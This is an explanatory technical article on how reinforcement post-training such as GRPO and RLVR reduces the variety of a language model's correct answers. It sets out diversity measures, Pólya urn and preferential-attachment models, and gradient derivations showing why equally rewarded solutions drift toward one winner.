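# Rich-get-richer dynamics and loss of behavioral diversity under reinforcement post-training

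## How reinforcement post-training works and how diversity is measured

Reinforcement post-training comes late in the making of a language model, after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and usually to follow instructions. Developers give the model prompts, score the answers it writes, and adjust its parameters so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable. They do this mostly for mathematics, programming and other work where answers are easy to score. Because the model is trained on its own answers, an answer it already gives often comes up in training more than one it gives rarely. This feedback resembles the rich-get-richer processes that mathematicians have studied in urns and growing networks, and it can make a model more accurate while reducing the variety of its correct answers.

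Graph coloring gives a small example. A prompt lists numbered points and the lines between them, fixes the colors of a few points, and asks for the rest. Only three colors are allowed, and no line may join two points of the same color. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on such problems. On one problem with six valid colorings, the model became more accurate, and its correct answers converged on a single coloring even though all six earned the same reward throughout training.

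### From scores to a policy

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. The resulting distribution over all complete answers to a prompt is the model's policy, written π.

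Theorists often simplify this to one softmax over a short list of complete answers, as Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) do in the controlled experiments in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*. For example, three answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising only the first score by 0.5 changes the probabilities to 77%, 17% and 6%. The second and third answers become less likely even though their scores stay the same, because the probabilities must add up to one.

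A softmax gives every answer a probability above zero. But Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that training and testing both use a finite number of samples, so an unlikely answer may never appear. The chance that an answer with probability s appears at least once in n samples is 1 − (1 − s)^n. For an answer with a probability of one in ten thousand and a group of 16 samples, that chance is about 0.16%.

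### The training loop

Researchers on this subject mostly assume the training loop from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). One round works as follows.

1. The trainer draws a prompt, or more often a batch of prompts.
2. The current model writes several complete answers to each prompt. Each answer is a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64; d'Aliberti and colleagues used 16.
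3. A program or a second model gives each rollout a reward.
4. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group, which yields the rollout's advantage.
5. The optimizer changes the parameters so that the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and the tokens of those with a negative advantage less so.

The next round samples from the updated model. d'Aliberti and colleagues repeated this cycle 3,072 times in each run, making eight passes over 384 problems with one prompt per update.

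In *DeepSeekMath* the reward came from a learned model that scored each answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, replaces that model with a check: the reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The average reward on a prompt x is then simply the total probability that the policy puts on correct answers,

J(π) = Σ π(y | x), summed over all correct answers y,

and the sum does not depend on how the policy divides that probability among them, a gap that Lochab and colleagues put at the root of the convergence. A policy that always gives the same valid coloring and a policy that gives all six equally often both score a perfect 1.

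### Advantages in a group of eight

Raw rewards make a poor training signal, because a reward of 1 means little on a prompt where every rollout succeeds. Older methods trained a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's own average as the baseline and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

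Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each of the six wrong ones gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

The exact advantages depend on how the standard deviation is computed, which *OR Else* (2026) notes varies between implementations. Dividing by seven instead of eight inside the variance gives +1.62 and −0.54 here. The Dr. GRPO variant, used in the graph-coloring example, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages stay at +0.75 and −0.25. Dividing by it doubles every advantage when four of eight rollouts are correct and roughly triples them when one or seven are. GRPO therefore gives more weight to prompts where nearly all rollouts are right or nearly all are wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement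 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal in that round.

Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, so a clumsy step in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Both correct rollouts get +1.73 whichever solutions they contain. If they contain two different colorings, each is reinforced once, but if they contain the same coloring, it is reinforced twice and the other five valid colorings are not reinforced.

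GRPO limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. For each token, it computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and moving that ratio outside a narrow band (0.8 to 1.2 in the runs of d'Aliberti and colleagues) does not increase the objective further.

### The KL penalty

Many recipes also charge the model for drifting away from a reference policy, usually a copy of the model from before the training. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, times a coefficient β:

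KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Suppose the reference gives two correct answers a probability of 50% each, and the trained policy has moved to 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.37. At β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty is about 0.015, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The penalty is small, but it is the only term in the objective that depends on the split between the two answers, because both receive the same reward. Lochab and colleagues set β to zero throughout to isolate the effect of the reward.

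Researchers observed reduced variety before RLVR became common. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that models trained by reinforcement on human preferences wrote much less varied summaries of a given text than models trained only on example summaries, by two of three measures. Raising the KL coefficient lowered variety further. On puzzles with several solutions, however, d'Aliberti and colleagues later found that a stronger KL penalty preserved more diversity but somewhat reduced accuracy, so the penalty's effect seems to depend on the task.

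### What pass@k measures

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance that at least one of k independent tries succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.05, pass@1 is 5%. The chance that all 64 attempts fail is 0.95^64, or about 3.8%, so pass@64 is about 96.2%.

The pass@k curve flattens quickly. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a success rate p of one in eight puts pass@256 within about 10^−15 of certainty. On a single problem, pass@k can fall only if p falls. Over a whole benchmark, though, average pass@1 and average pass@256 can move in opposite directions. For example, if two problems have success rates of 50% and 2%, average pass@1 is 26% and average pass@256 is above 99%. If training moves the rates to 70% and 0.1%, average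 pass@1 rises to 35%, but average pass@256 drops to about 61% because the second problem now usually goes unsolved even in 256 attempts.

Chen and colleagues saw a milder form of this in a real run. Between the fifth and twentieth epochs, pass@1 on two mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The standard way to estimate pass@k from a set of samples is to compute the fraction of all k-sample subsets that contain at least one correct sample. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that estimating p from the samples and putting it into the formula gives a result that is too low on average. For example, if one of four samples is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so the standard estimate of pass@2 is 0.5, while the formula gives 1 − (3/4)² = 0.44.

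### Four quantities that go by the name of diversity

Papers on this subject use "diversity" for several quantities. The four most common are token entropy, the number of distinct answers, pass@k and mode diversity, and a model can gain on one while losing on another.

**Token entropy** is the model's uncertainty about the next token, −Σ p(v) log p(v), averaged over all the steps of its answers. It takes little compute, and many training teams monitor it. It also depends on wording, so a model that always gives the same coloring can still have high token entropy if it varies the sentence before it. Wu and colleagues drew 32 answers per question from models before and after RLVR and computed both the token entropy and the entropy of the final answers. For ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for unusually long, token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while answer entropy fell from 1.30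 to 0.66. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, a relative of GRPO, token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 while answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. Both measures fell for other models in the comparison. Part of the fall in answer entropy is an improvement, since the measure includes wrong answers and ProRL's accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4% over the same training. Still, token entropy is no guide to whether final answers are becoming more or less varied.

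Restoring a trained model's entropy does not restore what training removed. Raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the softmax, makes the model's output more random. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) describes raising the temperature until the trained model's entropy matched the original model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original model's.

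**The number of distinct answers** is a count, usually of different correct solutions among K samples. Let P be the chance that a sample is correct and q_c the share of the correct answers that belongs to solution c. The expected count is then

distinct@K = Σ_c [1 − (1 − P q_c)^K]

P complicates the measurement of diversity because a model that is right more often produces more correct samples, which gives a rare solution more chances to appear even if that solution has become rarer among the correct answers.

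**Pass@k** also depends on P in the same way, and not on the shares. People treat it as a measure of diversity because a model with several approaches should solve more problems over many tries. That is a reasonable argument about the effects of diversity, but pass@k doesn't measure diversity directly. On a problem with six valid colorings, pass@k for a given P is the same whether the model can produce one of them or all six.

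**Mode diversity** leaves accuracy out of the calculation. A solution mode is a class of correct answers that share one approach or one final object, however they are worded. For graph coloring the mode is the finished coloring. For a puzzle that asks for 18 from the numbers 3, 6 and 9, the sum 3 + 6 + 9 and the expression 9 × 6 / 3 are two modes, while 6 + 3 + 9 is the same mode as the sum. Mode diversity is the chance that two correct answers drawn at random belong to different modes:

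mode diversity = 1 − Σ_c q_c²

Ecologists call this measure the Gini–Simpson index and use it for species diversity. It is 0 when every correct answer belongs to one mode and 1 − 1/m when m modes have equal shares, so six colorings with equal shares give 0.83. The reciprocal of Σ q_c² is the effective number of modes, which is easier to picture. In this example it is 6.

A model's success rate can rise while the diversity of its correct answers falls. In a hypothetical example, a model solves a coloring problem 5% of the time before training, with all six colorings equally common among its correct answers. After training, it succeeds 90% of the time, but one coloring makes up 95% of the correct answers and the other five make up 1% each.

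| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 5% | 90% |
| pass@8 | 34% | over 99.9% |
| Distinct correct colorings in 8 samples | 0.39 | 1.35 |
| Mode diversity | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Effective number of modes | 6.0 | 1.1 |

In the first three rows, the training looks like a success on every measure, including variety. d'Aliberti and colleagues saw the same effect in their runs, where the number of distinct solutions sometimes rose because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of alternatives.

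Mode diversity requires at least two correct answers to a prompt, so it is undefined on problems that a model almost never solves. It also depends on what the researcher counts as a different solution, which is easy to decide for colorings and much harder for proofs or essays.

In the table, the concentration on one coloring is an assumption. Under what conditions does training give one solution nearly all the probability? What else does a model lose when it loses the other solutions? Can a change in the training prevent the loss while keeping the gain in accuracy?

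## Urn models and preferential attachment: when feedback ends in one winner

The Pólya urn is a standard probability model for a process that reinforces whatever it has just produced. The urn holds balls of several colors. At each step, we draw a ball at random and return it with another ball of the same color. Eggenberger and Pólya introduced the urn in 1923, and *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) lists the spread of infectious disease among the things Pólya meant it to model. When we apply the model to post-training, each color represents a solution mode and each draw represents a correct rollout.

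In Pólya's urn, a color with more balls gains balls faster, but it doesn't take over. A color takes over only if the feedback is stronger than Pólya's or the steps stay large as the process goes on.

### Pólya's urn by hand

An urn starts with one red ball and one black, and each ball drawn is returned with another of the same color. If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3. Two reds in a row therefore have probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blacks also have probability 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. So after two draws the urn is equally likely to hold one, two or three red balls. This pattern continues, so after 98 draws the urn holds 100 balls, and every number of red balls from 1 to 99 is equally likely.

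The pattern holds because the probability of a sequence of draws of a given length depends only on how many are red, not on their order. For example, red, red, black has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and red, black, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12.

The leading color gains more balls on average, but its expected share stays the same. If R of the N balls are red, the expected share of red after the next draw is

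(R/N) × (R + 1)/(N + 1) + (1 − R/N) × R/(N + 1) = R/N

The share of red is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must converge, so the share settles to a limit in every run, though the limit differs from run to run. If the urn starts with *a* red balls and *b* black balls, the limit follows a Beta distribution with density proportional to x^(a−1) (1 − x)^(b−1).

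If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every final share is equally likely. Half of all runs end with a split more even than 75 to 25, and one run in ten ends with one color above 95%. If the urn starts with two red balls and one black, the density of red's final share x is 2x. The chance that red ends below one half is the area under 2x from 0 to 1/2, so black ends ahead in one run out of four despite starting in the minority.

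The final share is never exactly 0 or 1, so the urn settles into a random split rather than a monopoly. With more colors, one color is even less likely to dominate. If the urn starts with one ball of each of six colors, like the six valid colorings in the graph problem, expected mode diversity falls from 0.83 to 0.71, and the chance that any one color ends above 95% is about two in a million.

Larger early steps spread the outcomes further apart. When each draw adds Δ balls instead of one, the Beta limit given in *Pólya Thresholds Graphs* (2026) has parameters a/Δ and b/Δ. With one ball of each color at the start and ten new balls per draw, one color ends with more than 95% of the balls in about three runs out of four, though both colors still keep a positive share.

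### The feedback exponent

In Pólya's urn, a color with 60% of the balls has a 60% chance on the next draw. Hill, Lane and Sudderth generalized the model in 1980 by letting that chance be any function of the share. The most common choice raises the share to a power α, the feedback exponent. For two colors, with x the share of red,

P(red) = x^α / (x^α + (1 − x)^α)

A red share of 60% gives red a 55% chance at α = 0.5, a 60% chance at α = 1 and a 69% chance at α = 2. There are three cases:

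- Below 1, the leading color gains less than its share of the new balls, and the shares even out.
- At 1, the urn is Pólya's, and a random split persists.
- Above 1, the leading color gains more than its share, and eventually one color takes every further draw.

The same holds for any number of colors. *Weighing the "Heaviest" Polya Urn* (Chen, 2014), which uses d bins instead of colors, gives the fullest bin's limiting share as 1/d when the exponent is below 1 and as 1 when the exponent is above 1.

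Hill, Lane and Sudderth's analysis explains the switch. In the long run, a color's share can only settle where it equals the chance of drawing that color. With an exponent above 1, this happens at 0, 1/2 and 1. The balance at 1/2 is unstable because random draws always produce a lead, and the leading color then gets a share of new balls larger than its current share. The share therefore ends at 0 or 1. The rule doesn't have to be a power. In one of Pemantle's examples, each new ball takes the majority color of three draws, and the share also ends at 0 or 1.

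The economist W. Brian Arthur used such urns in the 1980s to explain how one technology comes to control a market, as VHS did after competing with Betamax. If buyers choose in proportion to what others already own, market shares settle at a random split. If economies of scale raise the exponent above 1, one product gets a monopoly, and early chance events largely decide which one, so an inferior product can win.

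When the exponent is 2, one color can take over early. If the urn again starts with one ball of each color and the first draw is red, the chance that the next is red is 4/5, and it rises to 9/10, then 16/17, and so on as long as red keeps coming up. The chance that every draw is red, including the first, is the product of n²/(n² + 1) over all n from 1 upward, which equals π/sinh π, or about 0.272. Black has the same chance, so in about 54% of runs the first color drawn is the only color ever drawn. In the other 46%, each color comes up at least once before one of them takes over.

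At exponent 1, the chance that every draw after a first red is also red is zero. The probability that the next n draws are all red is 2/(n + 2), which is about 2% for 100 draws and approaches zero as n grows.

### Why the switch comes at exactly 1

Herman Rubin found a short proof, which Oliveira sets out in full in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*. The proof gives each color its own independent random clock. A color with j balls waits an exponentially distributed time, with mean 1/j^α, before it gets the next one. The next ball is then red or black with exactly the same probabilities as in the urn.

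At exponent 2 the average waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which sum to about 1.64, so each clock would ring infinitely often in a finite time. One color reaches infinitely many balls first, while the other still has a finite number. Since the urn has made infinitely many draws by then, the slower color never gets another ball. At exponent 1 the average waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, whose sum is infinite. Neither clock rings infinitely often in a finite time, and both colors keep gaining balls forever. The sum of 1/j^α is finite for every exponent α above 1 and infinite for the rest, so the switch between these two outcomes happens at exactly 1.

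Oliveira calculated how long a monopoly takes to form with two colors, which the proof leaves open, and found that it can take very long. After n draws, the probability that the losing color still has some fixed fraction of the balls, say 10%, falls roughly as n^(1−α). Making ten times as many draws cuts this probability by about 90% when the exponent α is 2, but by only about 20% when it is 1.1. An exponent slightly above 1 therefore guarantees a single winner in theory, but a real process may not make enough draws to produce one.

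A lead is hard to reverse, though. Oliveira shows that if the urn already holds many balls and one color has 52% of them, its share will very probably never fall back to 51%.

### Networks and a steady supply of new options

Growing networks show the same switch. In preferential attachment, each new node links to an existing node, and is more likely to choose one that already has many links. The usual example is a new scientific paper citing one that is already popular. *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks*, by Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz, makes a node's chance of receiving the new link proportional to a power of the number of links it already has, and solves the model for every value of that power.

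At exponent 1, the number of links per node follows a power law: two-thirds of nodes have only one link, and a few have many. In the simplest version, the best-connected of a million nodes has on the order of a thousand links, or 0.1% of the total. Below exponent 1, it has far fewer. Above 1, a single node eventually connects to nearly all the others. Above 2, there is a nonzero chance that every new node links to the first one. The formula from Krapivsky and colleagues puts this chance at 27% for exponent 3, the same π/sinh π as before.

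These were physicists' calculations without full proofs. In *Connectivity transitions in networks with super-linear preferential attachment*, Oliveira and Spencer later adapted Rubin's clocks to prove the central claim that exactly one node gets infinitely many links when the exponent is above 1. *The Magic of Networks Grown by Redirection* (2023) describes a change at exponent 1 from a condensed network with a single hub to a sparse network without one.

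Unlike Pólya's urn, the network keeps gaining new nodes. This difference matters at exponent 1, where no node keeps a fixed share of the links. Some urn models also gain new bins. In *On a preferential attachment and generalized Pólya's urn model* (2012), each new ball opens a new bin with probability p and otherwise goes into an existing one.

At exponent 1, this inflow slowly erodes every early lead. The expected number of balls in an old bin grows as n^(1−p) while the total grows as n, so the bin's share shrinks as n^(−p). On average, the oldest bin has about 26% of the first million balls at p = 0.1 and about 0.1% at p = 0.5. *Modeling trend progression through an extension of the Polya Urn Process* (2015) reports that bin sizes follow a power law with exponent 1 + 1/(1 − p), so there are always some large bins and many small ones.

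When the exponent is above 1, one bin still comes to dominate despite the inflow of new bins, although its share can't exceed 1 − p because new bins take the rest. Adding new options is therefore a weak safeguard on its own against a single winner when feedback is strong.

### What happens when the steps stop shrinking

In Pólya's urn, each new ball counts for less than the one before. If the urn holds N balls and the drawn color has share p, the draw changes that share to

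(1 − η)p + η, where η = 1/(N + 1)

and multiplies every other share by 1 − η. The step η is 1/3 on the first draw from two balls and 1/1,001 once the urn holds a thousand. This is why the split settles. By then, a single draw hardly changes anything.

Suppose instead that η stays constant. The chance of drawing a color still equals its share, so the feedback exponent is still 1 and no color has an advantage. The expected share of a color after the next draw is

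p × [(1 − η)p + η] + (1 − p) × (1 − η)p = p

just as in the urn. But the random steps no longer get smaller, and the shares can't settle anywhere between 0 and 1. One color ends up with everything. Change of this kind, from sampling chance alone, is neutral drift. Biologists know it as genetic drift, which can fix one variant of a gene in a small population even if the variant brings no benefit.

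Because the expected share never changes, a color's chance of winning equals its initial share. Six colorings that start out equal each have a one-in-six chance of winning, and an option that starts at 10% has a one-in-ten chance. The same argument gives a measure of lock-in, the state in which one option holds nearly all the probability and further training does not undo it in practice. An option that has fallen to 0.1% still has a one-in-a-thousand chance of eventually winning.

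The loss of diversity also follows a simple rule. Let S be the sum of the squared shares, so that diversity is 1 − S. Averaging over all possible draws, the expected value of S after one step is

(1 − η)² S + 2η(1 − η) S + η² = (1 − η²) S + η²

Subtracting this from 1 gives (1 − η²)(1 − S). Each step therefore multiplies the expected diversity by 1 − η². At η = 0.05 the factor is 0.9975, and the half-life is ln 2 / −ln(0.9975), or about 277 steps. Halving η makes the half-life four times as long.

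Pólya's urn follows the same rule, but its steps shrink. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, successive draws multiply the expected diversity by 1 − 1/9, 1 − 1/16, 1 − 1/25 and so on. The infinite product of these factors is 2/3, so the urn loses a third of its expected diversity, whereas a constant step loses all of it.

Pemantle proved a general test for urns in which each step adds balls of only one color. The test measures each step relative to the size of the urn. As Sidorova (2018) restates it in *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback*, a color's share is certain to end at 0 or 1 exactly when the sum of the squares of these relative steps is infinite. The sum is finite in Pólya's urn, where the relative steps shrink roughly as 1/N, and infinite when they stay constant.

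Psychologists used the constant-step rule long before anyone trained a language model. In one experiment Pemantle describes, a person repeatedly guessed whether a lamp would flash. In the simplest model of this experiment, a correct guess moved the probability of that guess a fixed fraction of the way toward 1, and a wrong guess left the probabilities unchanged.

### Groups of draws

Averaging over a group of rollouts, as GRPO does, weakens neutral drift. If each update moves a step of size η toward the average of K independent draws, the expected diversity is multiplied by 1 − η²/K at each step. With η = 0.05, increasing K from 1 to 16 raises the half-life of diversity from 277 steps to about 4,400.

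Sidorova's own theorem concerns an urn that keeps all its balls and gains new ones in batches, which may grow at any rate. The colors of the new balls in a batch are drawn independently. At exponent 1, no color ends up with a share of 0 or 1. A very large batch can still be big relative to the urn, but by then its mix of colors is so close to the urn's that it hardly changes the shares. A training run with a fixed group size and a constant learning rate lacks this protection, because its groups stay small and its steps don't shrink, so the shares keep drifting.

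Neutral drift may still be too slow to matter. In the graph-coloring runs of d'Aliberti and colleagues, training visited each problem only eight times. At η = 0.05, eight steps remove about 2% of the expected diversity, even with a single draw per step. If neutral drift caused the convergence on one coloring, the steps must have been much larger, or updates on other problems must also have moved the shares. The alternative is that the feedback exponent was above 1.

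### From the urn to the training run

Lochab and colleagues use Pólya's urn and preferential attachment to explain why RLVR collapses onto a few solutions. In their version of the urn, each step draws K balls and adds balls in proportion to the colors drawn. They write that one color then dominates with positive probability. This is true if "dominates" means holding more than half the balls, but a majority isn't collapse. The claim is false for the plain urn if the word means holding nearly all the balls in the long run. When each draw adds one ball, their process is the exponent-1 case of Sidorova's theorem with a fixed batch size, and no color ends up with everything.

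The slip doesn't undermine their main result, because their collapse theorem depends on the softmax gradient, not the urn. But it matters for anyone who uses the urn to explain collapse, because the rich get richer in Pólya's urn and every color still survives. To explain collapse, one has to show that training takes steps that don't shrink or that its feedback exponent is above 1.

| In the urn | In training | Main difference |
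|---|---|---|
| Ball counts | Probabilities of the solution modes | A policy has no growing total that makes later rollouts count for less |
| Draw | Rollout | Wrong rollouts change the policy too |
| Step size | Roughly the learning rate times the advantage | It shrinks as the urn fills, but in training only if the learning rate or the advantages shrink |
| Feedback exponent | How a mode's expected reinforcement depends on its share | The modeler chooses it for an urn; in training it follows from the reward and the gradient |

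The match is loosest in the treatment of rewards, baselines and shared parameters.

Pólya's urn adds a ball after every draw, whereas training reinforces an answer only if it scores well. Pemantle describes an urn for medical trials that is closer to training. Each draw selects the treatment for the next patient and adds a ball only if that treatment works. If two treatments work equally often, the split between them settles at a random value, as in Pólya's urn. If one works more often, its share approaches 1, provided that each draw changes the shares by a small enough amount. When these changes shrink more slowly than 1/n, where n is the number of draws, the worse treatment has a positive probability of taking over, because a lucky early run can leave the better one with too few trials to recover. Under RLVR, all correct solutions to a problem earn the same reward, so the split among them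 corresponds to the case of equally effective treatments.

Drawing from an urn never reduces the count of any color, but GRPO's baseline makes a wrong rollout lose probability to other answers. The baseline can also stop learning on a problem, because a group in which every rollout is correct provides no learning signal. Training on an easy problem may therefore stop while several solutions still have substantial probability, whereas an urn with constant steps continues until one color has everything.

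Adding a red ball to an urn leaves the number of black balls unchanged. A language model, however, uses the same parameters for every answer, so an update toward one solution also changes the probabilities of others, on that prompt and elsewhere. Even slight spillover of this kind can change an urn's limit. If each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn color and one of the other, the shares eventually return to one half each. *Quantitative Limit Theorems for Generalized Pólya Urns* (Neri and Pinto, 2026) covers urns in which a draw also adds balls of other colors, and gives conditions under which the shares approach fixed values that don't depend on the early draws.

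This is weak protection, since the imbalance in the 1,000-to-1 urn shrinks by only about 1.4% between the thousandth draw and the millionth. Spillover in a language model could also strengthen an imbalance. If reinforcing one style of solution on one problem makes that style more likely on hundreds of others, small random leads could add up to a preference across the whole model. Separate urns for each prompt could not reproduce this effect.

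## Why equally rewarded solutions do not keep equal shares

An urn ends with a single color if its feedback exponent is above 1 or if its steps never shrink. In training, the exponent depends on the reward, the way the model turns scores into probabilities, and the rule that updates the scores. With the simplest choice of each, the exponent is 2. Changing only the update rule lowers it to 1, so the reward alone can't explain collapse.

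### The objective leaves the split open

If a prompt has two correct answers, with probabilities π1 and π2, and one wrong answer, with probability π3, then the chance of a correct answer is p = π1 + π2. The RLVR objective for this prompt is p, regardless of how the policy divides p between the two correct answers.

Once all the probability is on correct answers, the gradient no longer favors any particular split among them, which Lochab and colleagues call indifference. Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that infinitely many policies reach the maximum reward whenever a prompt has at least two correct answers.

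Equal rewards explain why the objective won't restore a solution that the model has lost, but not why the model lost it. Once the model no longer makes mistakes, the objective is flat, and exact gradient ascent leaves a 60–40 split between two correct solutions unchanged. The split must therefore change earlier, while the model still makes mistakes, or through sampling noise.

### The log-ratio of two correct answers

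Raising the score z1 by a small amount raises π1 by π1(1 − π1) times that amount and lowers π2 by π1π2 times that amount. The net effect on p is π1(1 − π1 − π2), or π1(1 − p). Exact gradient ascent moves each score at a rate equal to its effect on p:

dz1/dt = (1 − p) π1

dz2/dt = (1 − p) π2

dz3/dt = −(1 − p) p

Here t is the amount of training, the learning rate times the number of steps. In a softmax, the logarithm of π1/π2 equals z1 − z2, so

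d/dt log(π1/π2) = (1 − p)(π1 − π2)

Suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, and a wrong answer with probability 0.5. The three scores change at rates of 0.15, 0.10 and −0.25, so the log-ratio of the first correct answer to the second grows at 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Both correct answers have the same advantage, 0.5, but the first gains more because the model gives it more often.

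The model samples an answer in proportion to its probability, so the answer's score rises in that proportion. A given rise in score then adds probability roughly in proportion to what the answer already has. Reinforcement therefore grows as the square of the probability, as in an urn model with a feedback exponent of 2.

The factor 1 − p comes from the baseline, and it makes the pressure fade as failures vanish. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) in a large group. This replaces 1 − p with √((1 − p)/p). In the example, the rate doubles from 0.05 to 0.10. At higher accuracy the division matters more, although small groups cancel much of the difference:

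| Accuracy | Factor without division | GRPO, very large group | GRPO, group of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.026 |

The last figure is so low because, at 99% accuracy, about 92% of groups of eight contain no failures and produce no update.

Lochab and colleagues derive the same growth in the log-ratio, but they hold the advantage of a correct answer fixed and therefore conclude that the divergence accelerates throughout training. If the advantage can fall, the divergence accelerates only briefly. In the example without division, the rate rises from 0.05 to a peak of about 0.055 at 65% accuracy, then falls to 0.0065 at 99%.

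### Where exact gradients lead

An appendix to *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that the leader among equally good options keeps increasing its lead. The model is a softmax over a list of fixed policies, with exact gradients and at least one inferior option. The proof replaces each score z with e^(−z), which always falls equally fast for two equally rewarded options. The difference between their two values therefore stays constant while both shrink, so their ratio grows.

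Geodesic, an alignment research group, gives a shorter proof. The log-ratio of the leading solution's probability to that of an equally rewarded one grows whenever the leader is ahead and some lower-reward option still has probability, so the lead can never reverse.

Neither proof shows whether the leader ends up with all the probability, and Barzdukas and colleagues list this as an open question. For their model, we can answer it using the sum of the scores. The rates of change always add up to zero (0.15 + 0.10 − 0.25 in the example), so the sum is constant. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the score of every inferior option falls without limit, so the score of at least one of the best options must rise without limit. The leader has the highest score, so its score does too. Its e^(−z) therefore goes to zero, while the runner-up's can't fall below the constant gap between the two. The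 ratio of the leader's probability to the runner-up's grows without bound, and the leader's probability approaches 1. Options that start exactly tied for the lead stay tied.

The same two constants, the gap and the sum, determine the split at any given accuracy. In the next table, every run starts with a 60–40 split between the two correct answers, and only the initial accuracy varies.

| Accuracy at the start | Leader's share of correct answers at 90% accuracy | At 99% accuracy |
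|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 83% |
| 10% | 82% | 92% |
| 1% | 92% | 97% |

The lead keeps growing as the model's success rate rises, so it grows more in a model that starts with more failures. GRPO's division doesn't alter these figures, because it multiplies all three rates by the same factor and so changes only how fast the policy moves along its path.

The collapse is very slow near the end. Late in training, a tenfold drop in the failure rate reduces the runner-up's share only about threefold. Without GRPO's division, each tenfold drop also takes about ten times as much training as the one before. Collapse is total in the limit in this model, but we can infer little from that about a run of ordinary length. A run that stops at 90% accuracy may keep a substantial second solution or almost none, depending on where it started.

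### Is the collapse inevitable?

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward and argues that it doesn't depend on the exploration strategy, regularization or optimization algorithm. The summary of *G²RPO* similarly describes GRPO's updates as making correct strategies compete until one dominates.

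The theorem in Sinha and colleagues covers any set of rewards. If a_i is the advantage of outcome i, then

d/dt log(π_i/π_j) = π_i a_i − π_j a_j

With two correct answers, this reduces to the formula above. They assume a softmax over outcomes and exact ordinary gradients. Under those assumptions, they are right about the final outcome for equally rewarded answers, provided that one starts ahead and the model sometimes fails. But they are wrong that the ratio grows exponentially, because the advantages shrink toward zero as accuracy rises, which slows the growth.

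The claim that the algorithm doesn't matter is also wrong. Ordinary gradient ascent measures the size of a step by how far the scores move. Natural gradient ascent measures it by how much the probabilities change. Both increase the average reward, and they take different routes. Barzdukas and colleagues work out the natural version in a remark. Each score rises at a rate equal to the answer's reward, whatever its probability, which gives

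dπ_i/dt = π_i (r_i − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward. This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how types spread through a population according to their fitness. Two correct answers have equal rewards, so their scores rise together and their ratio never changes. The example goes from 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10 at 90% accuracy, and eventually to 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The natural rule removes one of the two places where probability enters, and the exponent falls from 2 to 1.

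Sinha and colleagues write in their abstract that the log-ratio changes in proportion to the difference in reward. That describes the natural gradient, not the rule in their theorem. Under the natural gradient, the log-ratio of two equally rewarded solutions would stay constant, because the difference in reward is zero.

Their experiments do show strong convergence on one of several equally rewarded solutions. In one, an agent moves across a grid toward either of two endpoints with the same reward. The first endpoint can be reached by 35 paths and the second by 7. GRPO found both endpoints early in training but ended with nearly all samples at the first, even with an entropy bonus. If all 42 paths were equally likely at the start, the first endpoint began with 83% of the probability, so the run mostly shows a large initial lead growing. In another grid, with four symmetric high-reward regions,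 GRPO put most of its probability on one of them.

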